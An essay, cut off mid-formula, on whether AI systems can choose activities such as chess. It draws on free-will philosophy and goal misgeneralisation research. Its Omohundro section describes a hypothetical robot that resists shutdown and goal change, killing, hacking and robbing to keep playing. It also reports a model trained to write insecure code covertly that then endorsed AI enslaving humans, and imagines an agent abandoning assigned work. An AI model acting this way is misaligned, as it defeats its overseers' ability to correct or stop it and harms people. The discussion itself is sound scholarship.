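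McCarthy's criterion concerns what happens inside the machine, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a machine meets it. He compared two programs for tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses). One considers the possible moves and their consequences, while the other looks up each position in a table that lists the move to make. The programs could play identically, but only the first has free will in his sense. Real chess programs have used such tables for endgames with very few pieces. AlphaZero could also play in two ways. It compares continuations when it searches, but its network could play alone, without working out any consequences, by always taking the move to which it gives the highest probability.

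Behaviour can still be evidence of what happens inside. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. The prize then bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape that has practised on 32 of them succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, it has probably worked out where the prize will go, because it cannot have memorized the answers. *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, 2026) makes a related proposal, that the essential property of agency is the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether a system is an agent requires evidence about both its architecture and its behaviour.

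On McCarthy's account, Deep Blue chooses its moves but does not choose to play chess, because its list of actions contains only legal moves. The wire test gives the same result, because no series of chess moves amounts to writing a story.

McCarthy's rule can apply to whole activities as well as chess moves. A programmer could write a few lines of code that list playing chess, writing a story and doing nothing, estimate what each would lead to, and start the one that scores highest. This program would choose an activity in McCarthy's sense, but it would convince almost no one who doubts that a machine can decide to play, because the programmer would have typed in the scores.

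A language-model agent is harder to classify. If it opens a chess board because that command is a likely continuation of its prompt, it may be reacting directly, like AlphaZero's network without the search. If it lists three possible actions and what it expects from each, then takes one, it appears to follow McCarthy's procedure. It actually does so only if the written comparison affects which action it takes.

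### List's three conditions

List asks for more than a comparison of results. He holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

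List's account of beliefs and desires is close to the functional view. To find out whether a system has them, he follows Dennett and asks whether describing it as an agent explains its behaviour well. Dennett holds that a system is an agent by definition if one can usefully predict it in this way. List instead treats the success of the explanation as evidence that the system really is an agent, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

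The condition about alternatives is the hardest to reconcile with determinism. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which one describes a system. In case D, just after the agent has read that it may do as it likes, a complete description would list every bit in the computer, including the seed, and would allow only one next step. A description at the level of agency might be that the agent knows about a chess website, can write stories and has not started anything yet. Billions of different arrangements of bits fit that description. Some lead to chess and others to a story, so both are possible at the level of agency. List argues that this openness is real because the explanations that work best for agents are at that level and presuppose that the agent had more than one option.

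List doesn't claim that alternatives are enough for free will, though one could object that his account makes them too easy to come by. Even a tossed coin can land either way if one describes it only as a tossed coin, although an exact description of the throw may allow just one result. But a coin has no beliefs or goals, so it fails his other conditions.

Control requires that the agent would not have acted as it did without the relevant state, and that with that state it would have acted the same way in other, similar circumstances. List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would not have raised it without the intention to vote "yes", and with that intention he would have raised it even if his neurons had been in a slightly different state. The intention therefore explains why he raised his arm better than the exact state of his brain does.

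List disagrees with McCarthy about whether chess computers have free will. One can describe a chess computer as weighing its moves or, without mentioning choice, as a device that turns each position into exactly one next position. List thinks the second description explains the machine equally well, so ascribing free will to it is an over-interpretation. This is not entirely convincing, because nobody could write out the next position for every position in chess. In practice, one has to say that the computer plays whichever move scores best. List admits in a footnote that anyone who needs the scoring function to state the rule may not have eliminated choice. McCarthy seems to be right about moves, but that doesn't settle whether the computer chose to play.

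### The five cases

Applied to the choice of an activity, List's conditions separate the five cases fairly well.

In case A, the engine has no alternative to chess. The user's click made the difference between a game and no game.

The assistant in case B could decline or suggest gin rummy instead, so it has alternatives, and it may also be an intentional agent. But it would presumably have played gin rummy if the user had asked for that, so the user's request determined which game they played. The assistant may have agreed because of a goal, such as being helpful. In that case, it chose to go along with the user's choice of chess.

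The program in case C can start a game or wait another minute. It has no beliefs about chess and does not rank playing above waiting, so it fails the condition of agency. It also fails the condition of control, because the random number determines which it does.

Case D is the first that could meet all three conditions. The agent can do many things besides chess. If it looks for another chess website when the first one fails, describing it as an agent that wants to play helps explain its behavior. Whether it has control depends on facts missing from the case description: whether it would have written a story if it had ranked stories higher, and whether it would still have opened the board if the permission had been worded differently or the sampling had started from another seed. If a new seed alone would make it write poetry instead, the seed made the difference, and the agent did not decide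 on chess in List's sense.

In case E, the agent leaves its invoices to play chess without permission. That alone does not make case E stronger than case D, because List's conditions do not mention permission. An agent can meet them while doing something it is allowed to do, as people do on their days off. It can also fail them while acting without permission. For example, if an invoice from a chess club contained a link to a chess board, and the agent opened it only because it opens every link, it would have reached the board without any preference for chess. The lack of permission does rule out one rival explanation, that the agent played because it took its instructions as a hint to do something playful.

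The agents in D and E both needed somebody to start them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that such machines do not act on their own, because people initiate, supervise and manage what they do. List replies that a system can have free will while it is active even if it needs a prompt to start, and compares such a system to a hibernating animal. This seems right for chess, since a system that somebody else starts could still decide to play, just as a woman woken by an alarm clock on Saturday still decides how to spend the day.

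### Martela's claim and the objections

List set out three conditions and left open whether any existing system meets them. Frank Martela of Aalto University in Finland argued in 2025 that some do. He applied them to two agents built on language models. One was Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft and sets its own tasks there. The other was an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He found that both seem to meet all three conditions. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* quotes him as saying that for anything that does, "we can't but conclude that it has free will". He calls this functional free will, as opposed to physical free will. List avoids the distinction because it may suggest that the functional kind is inferior.

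Even if Martela is right, his examples do not show that a machine has chosen to play chess. Voyager can choose between tasks in Minecraft, but it cannot leave Minecraft for another game. A drone chooses how to carry out its mission. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela also says that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct an AI how to behave. Meeting the three conditions does not settle whether goals that come from designers can be the machine's own.

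Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects the approach behind both arguments. Much as Searle said of Deep Blue's symbols, he holds that a language model's outputs have meaning only because people give it to them, and that describing the model *as if* it had beliefs does not change this. He also argues that an agent must take its actions as its own and be able to stand by them or disown them. A model may state in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. Keshet adds that making a model write out its reasoning and compare several answers does not help, because the model still selects by likelihood, consistency or an external score, and never recognizes a reason as a reason.

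Keshet's argument is about moral responsibility, which List treats as a further question beyond choice. List says that great apes probably make choices but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. A young child who gets out the chess set has decided to play, even if nobody would hold her to that decision. Much of what Keshet requires is therefore unnecessary for a decision to play chess. His description of the machinery also proves less than he thinks, since a similar description of neurons would not show that people have no goals. His point about consistency is stronger. If an agent's apparent preference for chess disappears whenever someone rephrases the prompt, there is little reason to say it has that preference.

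Another difficulty is that List's test for free will depends on who is explaining the system. He would attribute free will to a system that is too complex to explain in practice without mentioning choice. McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who could predict a chess program's move by following the electronics, and who would never need to describe anything as an agent. If human researchers learned to do the same with language models, it would be odd to say that the models had lost their free will as a result. List can reply that only the evidence for free will depends on the observer, not the capacity itself. But he then needs to say what the capacity is, and McCarthy's two-part process is a good candidate.

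### Picking and choosing

If determinism does not prevent a machine from deciding, the machine does not need randomness to decide, and randomness may not even help. *Picking and Choosing* (1977), by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes two ways of settling on an option. People choose when they decide on the basis of reasons, and they pick when they are indifferent between the options. For example, a shopper may have a reason to buy Campbell's soup but no reason to take one can rather than the identical one beside it, so the shopper picks a can.

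Picking is often sensible. For example, someone may pick a hotel because comparing them in detail would take more time than it is worth. A person can also toss a coin to decide between chess and a film. The result determines the activity, but the person chose to spend the evening on one of the two and to decide by coin toss.

The program in case C does not even pick, because it has no reason to play or to wait and no preference between them. The programmer decided that a certain random number would start a game. Replacing the random number with a timer would make the start of each game predictable, but the program would still not be deciding anything.

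Randomness could play a smaller role in case D. Suppose the agent ranks chess and writing a story equally, and both well above doing nothing. Sampling might then select chess, much as a shopper takes one of several identical cans of soup. The agent would have chosen to do one of two things it liked rather than nothing, and picked between them at random. If it ranks chess clearly higher and sampling makes it write a story anyway, randomness has interfered with its choice.

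In *Artificial Intelligence and Agency* (2024), Swanepoel and Corks use ties as a test of agency. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone with equally good reasons to become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. Tossing a coin seems wrong for such an important decision. Chang argues that the person can *make* something a reason by an act of will. She can take her secret love of sequins as her reason for joining the circus, and so commit herself to being someone who cares about sequins. According to Swanepoel and Corks, machines cannot do this. If several neural networks vote on whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat and tie, the system may check which animal was more common in training or compare how confident the networks were. If that fails, it may follow an arbitrary rule, such as siding with the lowest-numbered network, or draw a number at random.

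These systems sort pictures, and nobody thought they were deliberating. A language model could write that it will play chess because it likes the way knights move. That might be a commitment or only a plausible sentence. Keshet raises this kind of question, and the voting networks do not help to answer it. It would also be strange to require this ability for deciding, since most people who sit down to play chess feel more like chess than anything else and have no tie to break.

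Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also suggested that picking may be central to what people are. Someone who plays chess because she enjoys it, and enjoys it because she likes hard problems, will eventually reach a liking she has no further reason for. If she can still choose chess, an agent does not need a further reason for every preference in order to choose.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

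In 1843, Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version of the view that machines only do as they are told. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. To a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise, he replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", often because he had calculated hastily or taken risks in his reasoning. He expected critics to credit such surprises to a creative act of his own mind, not to the machine. He thought this variant rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact sees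 all its consequences at once. Someone who knows every line of a program may still not know what it will do.

Turing was right that machines can surprise us, and chess has confirmed it. Deep Blue's designers could not have told Kasparov its next move without running the machine. But if surprise were enough for a decision, Deep Blue would have decided to play chess, and so would the program in case C, whose next game not even its programmer can foresee. Surprise also depends on who is watching, even though the program works the same way for everyone. A chess program's move would not surprise McCarthy's Martians, or someone who ran the same program on another computer, while a human player might only be able to narrow it down to two moves.

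A decision also doesn't have to be surprising. List prefers drinks without alcohol and orders one every time he goes to a restaurant. His friends can predict this because they know what he likes, but he still chooses the drink. Likewise, an agent that opens a chess board whenever it has a free hour would be predictable, and its regularity would be better evidence of a preference for chess than a single unexpected game.

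Turing's reply about surprise does not fully answer Lovelace's objection, which was about whether a machine can "originate" anything. Nobody orders the agent in case D to play chess, but its developers may have trained it on millions of pages by people who love the game, or rewarded it for being playful. They could then say that the choice originated with them, even if it surprised them.

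## When a goal counts as the machine's own

The claim that an agent's choice of chess originated with its developers suggests an argument that lets machines choose but denies that the choices are ever their own:

1. A choice is an agent's own only if nobody else supplied the goals behind it.
2. An AI's makers supplied its goals.
3. So no AI makes choices of its own.

List's three conditions for free will do not answer this argument, because none of them concerns where goals come from. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä make a similar argument, drawing on the philosopher Alfred Mele. They argue that even if robots had every capacity that moral agency usually requires, their history as engineered products would undermine their autonomy, and with it their responsibility.

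The second premise fits how at least one company describes its work. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models, and plays a central part in training them. Anthropic also admits that the models might not always behave as the document describes, so they could have goals that nobody planned.

The first premise is too strong. A grandmother who wants a chess partner may set out to make her granddaughter love the game, and succeed. If the granddaughter still goes to a chess club thirty years later, it would be odd to say that the choice is really her grandmother's. Anyone who defends the premise has to explain what an AI's makers do to the AI that the grandmother did not do to her granddaughter.

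### Ernie and Professor Plum

Philosophers who write about free will have tested such explanations on imaginary people whom somebody designed or manipulated. Fischer's *The Zygote Argument remixed* quotes a story by Mele in which a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state. From these she works out how to assemble a zygote (a fertilized egg) that will grow into a man who brings the event about, and she creates it in a woman. The man, Ernie, grows up sane and self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks over what to do, judges that a certain action is best, and takes it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

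The first premise of Mele's zygote argument is that Ernie is not free or responsible for anything, because of the way Diana made him. The second is that there is no significant difference between the way his zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe. The conclusion is that nobody in such a universe is free or responsible. Mele himself is undecided about the first premise.

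Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion through four versions of an imagined murder, which *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism* quotes. In each, Professor Plum weighs his reasons and decides to kill White.

- In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will then decide to kill.
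- In Case 2, neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, with the same result.
- In Case 3, Plum's community trains him to reason this way before he is able to resist.
- In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, and the past and the laws of nature lead him to the same decision.

Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either.

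Plum's reasoning still responds to his circumstances after the neuroscientists press the button. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom imagines that they add exactly 15 "egoistic strength units", the smallest dose that will lead Plum to kill White. If Plum had just received an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units, so with only 15 he would have let White live. But the neuroscientists have calculated where his reasoning will lead in his actual circumstances.

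Most of these cases have counterparts in AI agents. An operator could insert the words "you have been longing for a game of chess" into an agent's prompt just before it decides what to do, which is much like pressing the button. A developer who rewards a model for choosing chess during training resembles the neuroscientists of Case 2, and one who trains it on human writing in general is closer to Plum's community. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that a process involving direct manipulation is not an exercise of intentional agency at all. If he is right, the agent with the altered prompt has not chosen chess, but an agent that acquired its taste for chess in training may have.

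If Pereboom's argument works, the granddaughter at the chess club is not responsible either, so the argument cannot show that AI is a special case. Anyone who denies ownership to machines but grants it to people has to find a difference between a designed agent and an ordinary one, and Mele and Pereboom say there is no such difference.

### What the makers wanted

Nobody chooses their genes or their early upbringing, so people's goals also come from outside. The most natural objection is that engineers want something from the machines they build, whereas evolution had no intentions when it produced creatures that enjoy games.

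Fischer argues that such intentions make no difference. He imagines that Mary and her partner John conceive Ernie by accident, despite using contraception. He thinks Ernie's responsibility thirty years later would surely be the same if they had wanted a baby, had wanted one with certain traits, or had timed the conception in the belief that it would make Ernie perform one particular action. In another version, a robot at a fertility clinic implants the zygote because a random-number generator produced a 1. Fischer cannot see why it should matter to Ernie if Diana had sneaked into the clinic and implanted the same zygote herself.

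Fischer calls his dispute with Mele a stalemate and doesn't claim to have refuted Mele's argument. Someone who starts with Diana will conclude that Ernie is not responsible and then extend this to everyone, while someone who starts with John and Mary will reach the opposite conclusion. Fischer sees no neutral reason to prefer either starting point. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, adds that ordinary people's intuitions about zygote cases do not support the argument.

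Other philosophers think a manipulator's intentions do matter. De Marco and Cyr examine several such views in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024). Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less blame or praise for an act if someone else effectively intended that act and intervened to bring it about. Marcela Herdova lists signs that one agent is another's tool. For example, the manipulator has an interest in the act and could have had the agent do something different simply by wanting it.

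De Marco and Cyr object that these views cannot explain cases without a manipulator. They describe Natalie, a gentle woman who kills her neighbour after a strange electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight. She seems no more responsible than she would be if scientists had changed her. Waller's view also implies that Carl is slightly less responsible for eating a chocolate bar if he ate it because a friend suggested it.

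Even if intentions do matter, they would not support the same conclusion about every AI. Loukides's AlphaGo with a loudspeaker fits Herdova's description of a tool, since its owners want it to invite people to play and could have it announce the weather instead. But the developers of the agent in case D may have aimed only at broad traits, such as curiosity, or rewarded it for progress in learning, without wanting it to play chess on a particular evening.

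*Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism* defends human responsibility differently, using P. F. Strawson's view that being responsible means being a fitting target of praise, blame and resentment. People can exempt Plum from blame because he was manipulated and still hold others responsible, but exempting everyone because determinism is true would destroy the practice of holding people responsible. This defence helps machines less, because people could exempt every AI on the ground that it has makers without changing how they treat one another.

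Fischer's point seems the stronger one when the choice is to play chess. Suppose two agents have identical weights, but one company trained its agent to like chess deliberately, while another did so by mistake when someone copied the wrong folder into the training data. The agents would make the same choices for the same reasons in every situation. The first company may bear more responsibility, but it is hard to believe that only the second agent chooses for itself.

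### Endorsement, reasons and history

If the makers' intentions do not settle whose goal it is, something about the agent might. Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that it depends on whether people want to be moved by their own desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but does not want that desire to move him, so he takes the drug against his own will. A willing addict is glad to have the desire and acts on a will that is his own. Frankfurt did not think it mattered how either addict came to be that way. De Marco and Cyr quote him in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* as holding that freedom and autonomy "do not depend on the origin of the conditions" behind a choice.

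An AI that has taken up chess might keep a file of notes that it reads at the start of every session. In case D, where it may do as it likes, it owns its choice in Frankfurt's sense if it wants its liking for chess to guide it. A note such as "keep an hour free for chess" would suggest that it does. In case E, the agent leaves its invoices to play. If it later recorded that it had wandered off again and asked the company to block the chess website, it would resemble the unwilling addict, even though it had disobeyed its instructions. If it was content to have gone, Frankfurt's test would favour ownership in case E too.

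The main weakness of this account is that makers can supply the endorsement along with the desire. A developer could train a model both to play chess and to write approving notes about it. In Pereboom's Case 1, Plum approves of his own desire to kill White, yet Pereboom expects most people to feel that the decision is not fully Plum's.

A second account is based on responsiveness to reasons. Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea of guidance control. In their view, people act freely when the mechanism by which they decide is their own and responds suitably to reasons. It need not respond to every good reason, but it would have led the person to act differently in some situations where there was enough reason to do so.

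Somebody could test this in case D by telling the agent that every game costs its owner fifty dollars. If the agent would then close the board and do something else, its choice of chess is responsive. In case E, somebody could tell it that forty people will go unpaid unless it finishes the invoices by morning. If it would go back to work, it had probably judged, rightly or wrongly, that the invoices could wait, whereas an agent that would keep playing whatever anyone told it looks more like a faulty machine. The account therefore allows that the goal could be the agent's own in both cases, but opening the board isn't enough to establish this in either.

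Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the person's own, which involves the person reflecting on their own agency. Pereboom replies that manipulators could bring this about too. He also points out that a bad smell or a lost football match can affect what people do without making their reasoning any less theirs. If so, a brief outside influence does not by itself remove ownership, and Fischer has to explain why the neuroscientists' button is different.

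Mele thinks the agent's past matters. He compares Chuck, who worked for years to become wholeheartedly cruel, with Sally, a gentle woman who wakes up with Chuck's values because psychologists implanted them while she slept. Chuck kills a man and Sally kills her neighbour. Their values and reasoning are now alike, but many people would blame only Chuck. One explanation is that the implanting bypassed Sally's ability to assess her new values and decide whether to keep them.

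Two chess-playing agents could differ in the same way. One starts with no preference among games, tries several over some months, keeps notes on them and gradually returns to chess more often. The other gets an overnight update that puts chess above everything else. In case D, both may open the same website at the same moment, but the choice is much more plausibly the first agent's own. The same distinction applies in case E. An agent that had always finished its invoices but left them undone the morning after such an update would be in Sally's position.

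This account is harder to apply to ordinary training. A model's weights begin as random numbers, so at the start there is no judgement for its makers to bypass. Mele's Ernie raises the same problem, because Diana finished her work before he could assess anything. Later training of a model that can already weigh reasons is more like what the psychologists did to Sally, particularly if the model would have rejected the change. But nobody can identify the step where one kind of training becomes the other.

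It is also unclear how much history an agent needs. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, considers imaginary agents who have just come into existence and have never done anything. He asks whether responsible agents must have a certain kind of history or must only lack the wrong kind. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) favours the first requirement. A newly started language model with no notes is about as close to Mele's imaginary agents as anything real. If it opens a chess board in its first minute, it fails the first requirement but might meet the second.

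None of these accounts requires an agent to create its goals from nothing. Frankfurt ignores where the goals came from, and Mele asks how the agent acquired them, not whether someone else was involved. The granddaughter's goal counts as her own on all three accounts, and an AI's could too, though perhaps not at first.

### A one-track mind

In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (1991), the computer scientist Arie Covrigaru and the psychologist Robert Lindsay approached the ownership of goals through the design of machines. They considered a chess computer that could beat all but a handful of people. Most people would still more readily call a dog, or even a worm, intelligent, and they empathize more with a simple robot. Covrigaru and Lindsay thought this was because the computer lacked autonomy. Giving it eyes, hands and batteries, so that it could move real pieces, would make it more humanlike,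 but they suspected that it would still seem less autonomous than a fish.

Unpredictability could not explain the difference, because they took dogs and computers alike to be deterministic. Nor could having goals, since people naturally describe a chess computer as trying to win. They concluded that it had the wrong kinds of goals, and they examined five distinctions:

| Kinds of goal | Does it matter for autonomy? |
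|---|---|
| Built in, or acquired later | No |
| Created inside the system, or outside it | No |
| One, or several | Yes: several |
| Subgoals, or top-level goals | Yes: top-level goals |
| Goals that end, or goals that the system must keep satisfying | Yes: some of the second kind |

The first two rows contradict the argument about makers. Covrigaru and Lindsay distinguished a system's *own* goals from *new* ones. Someone who can choose between watching television and going to the cinema makes an autonomous choice, even if they already had both goals. They argued that a deterministic system can only get a goal from outside or as a subgoal of something it is already doing, so all its goals depend in some way on its initial structure. If autonomy required goals without such origins, no deterministic system could be autonomous. New goals aren't enough for autonomy either. The UNIX operating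 system gets a new goal whenever a user starts a process, and a program could generate goals at random, but they called neither autonomous.

The important choice is between top-level goals, which are not steps towards one another. Solving a chess problem involves endless choices between subgoals, but a chess program has "a one-track mind" because it can do only one thing. The last row covers goals such as staying warm, which Covrigaru and Lindsay illustrated with washing up. A child whose mother asks him to do the dishes is finished when the sink is empty, while a maid who must always have clean dishes ready has a goal that returns after every meal. They thought a system needed some goals of this kind to keep going over time.

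Surprisingly, case E is clearer than case D on this account. Playing chess is not part of checking invoices, so an agent that switches from invoices to chess appears to have chosen between two separate goals. The agent in case D may have only one top-level goal, to comply with the message telling it to do as it likes, and it may be playing chess in order to comply. It would help to know whether that agent kept returning to chess after the message was gone.

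Covrigaru and Lindsay's criteria are easy to meet, however. The simple program that starts whichever activity its programmer scored highest would meet most of the criteria in their table if it also had a rule about keeping the battery charged. They would have accepted this, since they treated autonomy as a matter of degree and "in the eye of the beholder", and added other criteria, such as coping with a changing environment. But a person who wants to know whether a machine has really chosen to play needs more than a description that makes it seem to have chosen. Their account is more useful for identifying what a chess computer lacks than for deciding when a richer system has enough for its goals to count as its own.

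### The robot that refuses checkers

A machine might choose between chess and checkers (draughts) because its designers gave it both as goals. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Stephen Omohundro asked how such a system should weigh the two. He used economists' idea of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number based on how desirable it is. He is better known for describing what would happen if chess were the system's only goal.

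In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it forms the subgoal of staying switched on, although no programmer gave it that subgoal. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill him, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It also has reason to break into other computers for processing power and to rob banks so that it can hire chess tutors. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

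The robot would also resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 games of chess if its goal stays the same, and 600 if it has to divide its time between chess and checkers. When it decides, it still cares only about chess, so it refuses, however much it would enjoy checkers after the change. Many writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, have concluded that a rational agent will usually protect its final goal.

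Omohundro suggests that a system might make an exception when facing destruction, accepting a modified goal to save part of the old one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, develop this into a theory of bargaining. In their story, an AI that cares only about making paperclips changes its goal to give equal weight to the wishes of its frightened programmers, who might otherwise switch it off. This works only if others can see at least part of the goal. The chess robot might accept checkers on similar terms, since 600 wins are better than none, but it would still judge the change by the number of chess games won.

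Omohundro's reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary chess engines. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a reply from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project in Utrecht, points out that an engine's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, which contains chess positions but no plugs, roboticists or banks. More computing power would not take the engine outside that space. The project accepts that a machine with a wider search space could find the strategies Omohundro fears. Agents that can browse the web and run programs have such a space, so the reply doesn't cover them. But an agent like this might still want chess only in the limited way a person does. Someone who would like a game tonight doesn't usually try to maximize the probability of playing, and will go to bed if the power fails.

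A machine that resisted being switched off would therefore show only that it had some goal that being switched off would frustrate, not that it had chosen chess. Omohundro's robot is less free to decide whether to play than almost any human player, because it can reconsider everything except chess.

### Whether a machine could give up chess

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig denies that an intelligent machine must remain single-minded. He observes that engineers call a machine autonomous when it can work without human guidance towards a goal they have fixed, while philosophers have usually meant something stronger, the ability to decide one's own goal. He argues that an AI could have this stronger autonomy, though he does not claim that anyone could build one in 2020.

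He considers two objections to the view that final goals stay fixed, and finds neither conclusive. The first is that people sometimes abandon causes they have devoted their lives to, so perhaps machines could too. Defenders of the view answer that human minds are a muddle of instincts and influences, and that people who change course never had a single final goal. The second is that it seems foolish never to reconsider a goal. Defenders answer that this may be a human prejudice, and that a machine might see the same obstinacy as consistency.

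Totschnig mainly argues that an agent's goals depend on its understanding of the world, which changes as it learns. For one thing, that understanding affects what the goals mean. He borrows the example of an AI that has to make as many paperclips as possible and must decide whether a bent wire is still a paperclip once there is no paper left to clip. Omohundro's robot would similarly have to decide whether a game against a copy of itself counts, or whether two players who have memorized a perfect line of moves are still playing. More precise wording would help only up to a point, because any definition relies on other terms and on theories that may turn out to be false.

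Defenders of fixed goals can accept most of this, because the robot would still be trying to win at chess as it understood chess. Totschnig replies that when nobody can predict how a machine will reinterpret its goal, the machine is in practice determining the goal itself. That seems to credit the machine with too much, since a judge who interprets an old law in a surprising way has real discretion but has not given herself a new law.

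Totschnig also argues that the validity of a goal depends on understanding. An AI with a general understanding of the world would know that people pursue goals for the sake of values, and that no one has a reason to pursue a goal without a value behind it. It could then ask what winning at chess is good for, and drop the goal if it found no answer. Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible.

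A robot could fully understand the question of whether chess is worth playing and still have no motive to act on the answer. It might explain why winning another thousand games would be pointless and then keep playing. To give up chess because it serves no value, the robot would have to care about serving a value, and a defender of fixed goals will say that this was its final goal all along. Totschnig's argument works if recognizing that something is worthless can by itself weaken the desire for it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it can do so in humans.

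The opposing argument also assumes that the agent has one definite final goal and judges every change by it. A chess robot with an explicit utility function might be like that, but it is much less clear that a language model is. Nobody writes a list of final goals into a language model's weights, and further training can alter what the model pursues, whether or not the change serves its current goals. Its preferences might also shift with experience, as people lose interest in a hobby without deciding to.

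Totschnig may be asking for more than the chess question requires. Deciding to play chess is a choice of activity, which is less fundamental than revising one's final goals. The ability to revise its final goals would give a machine a very strong claim that they are its own, but a machine without that ability might still choose between chess and a story for reasons of its own.

### Goals that nobody intended

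An AI's makers do not always supply its goals in the sense that matters to people who stress intentions. Goal misgeneralisation can leave a system with a goal that its makers never wanted. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how this happens in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

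The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but instead of pursuing the intended goal it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had led to the same behaviour and the same reward, so nothing had taught the agent to prefer the coin. When the coin's position varied in even a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

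In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. It had apparently come to pursue a means as if it were an end, much like someone who takes up chess for money and still plays after becoming rich.

Later research has found related failures in other systems. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind gave the language model Gopher some examples in which a computer asks for the value of each unknown letter before it works out a sum. Gopher then asked a needless question even when the sum contained only numbers. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined a network that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in a maze. They found that it pursued several goals depending on the situation, and that eleven of its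 channels tracked where the cheese was. By changing the activity in these channels, they could partly control where the agent went. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile answers to some unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. These answers are weaker evidence of a goal than repeated actions would be, but nobody had trained the model on such answers.

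De Marco and Cyr describe a case that suggests a goal may not be the machine's own even if its makers did not intend it. The psychologists who alter Sally want her to kill her neighbour George, but they bungle the job and she kills another neighbour, Henry, instead. Only Sally planned Henry's death. Yet if she was not responsible for killing George in the original story, it is hard to see how the psychologists' incompetence could make her responsible for killing Henry. An accident, like the storm that changed Natalie, can give an agent goals that are no more its own than goals someone gave it deliberately.

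The case for calling the CoinRun agent's goal its own is weak on every account discussed here. The agent has no view about whether it wants to run to the right. It would not turn back for any reason someone gave it, and it never considered other games. The goal is inside the agent in that it helps explain what the agent does, but the agent has done nothing to make the goal its own.

An unintended liking for chess could be different. Suppose developers reward a model for solving difficult problems, and it comes to seek out chess whenever it has spare time. In case E, such a model leaves its invoices, plays for an hour and returns when somebody tells it the work is urgent. It has tried other games, can explain why it prefers chess, and keeps the preference when given the chance to change it. Nobody planned this, so the developers cannot say the model is merely carrying out their wishes. But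 whether the choice is the model's own depends on how it handles the preference, and the answer would be the same if the developers had wanted a chess player from the start.

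## How machines are built to select their own activities

A programmer can choose a machine's activities in advance by giving each one a score, but engineers also have less direct methods. Some give the machine needs that grow until it acts to meet them. Others reward it for learning, and many now use a language model to choose what it does next. Any of these methods could produce a machine that starts a game of chess nobody asked for, but they differ in how much people decide beforehand.

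### Built-in drives

A drive works much like a thermostat. The designers give the machine an internal variable, such as its energy level, and a set point, the value that variable should have. When the variable drifts away from the set point, the machine acts to bring it back. A machine with several drives needs a rule for choosing between them. The simplest rule is to act on whichever variable is furthest below its set point.

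Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, applied this rule to Reachy, a simulated robot. Reachy has three variables, thirst, hunger and curiosity, which all start at their set point of 0.5. Each then falls according to

*H* = 0.5 × exp(−*t*/τ),

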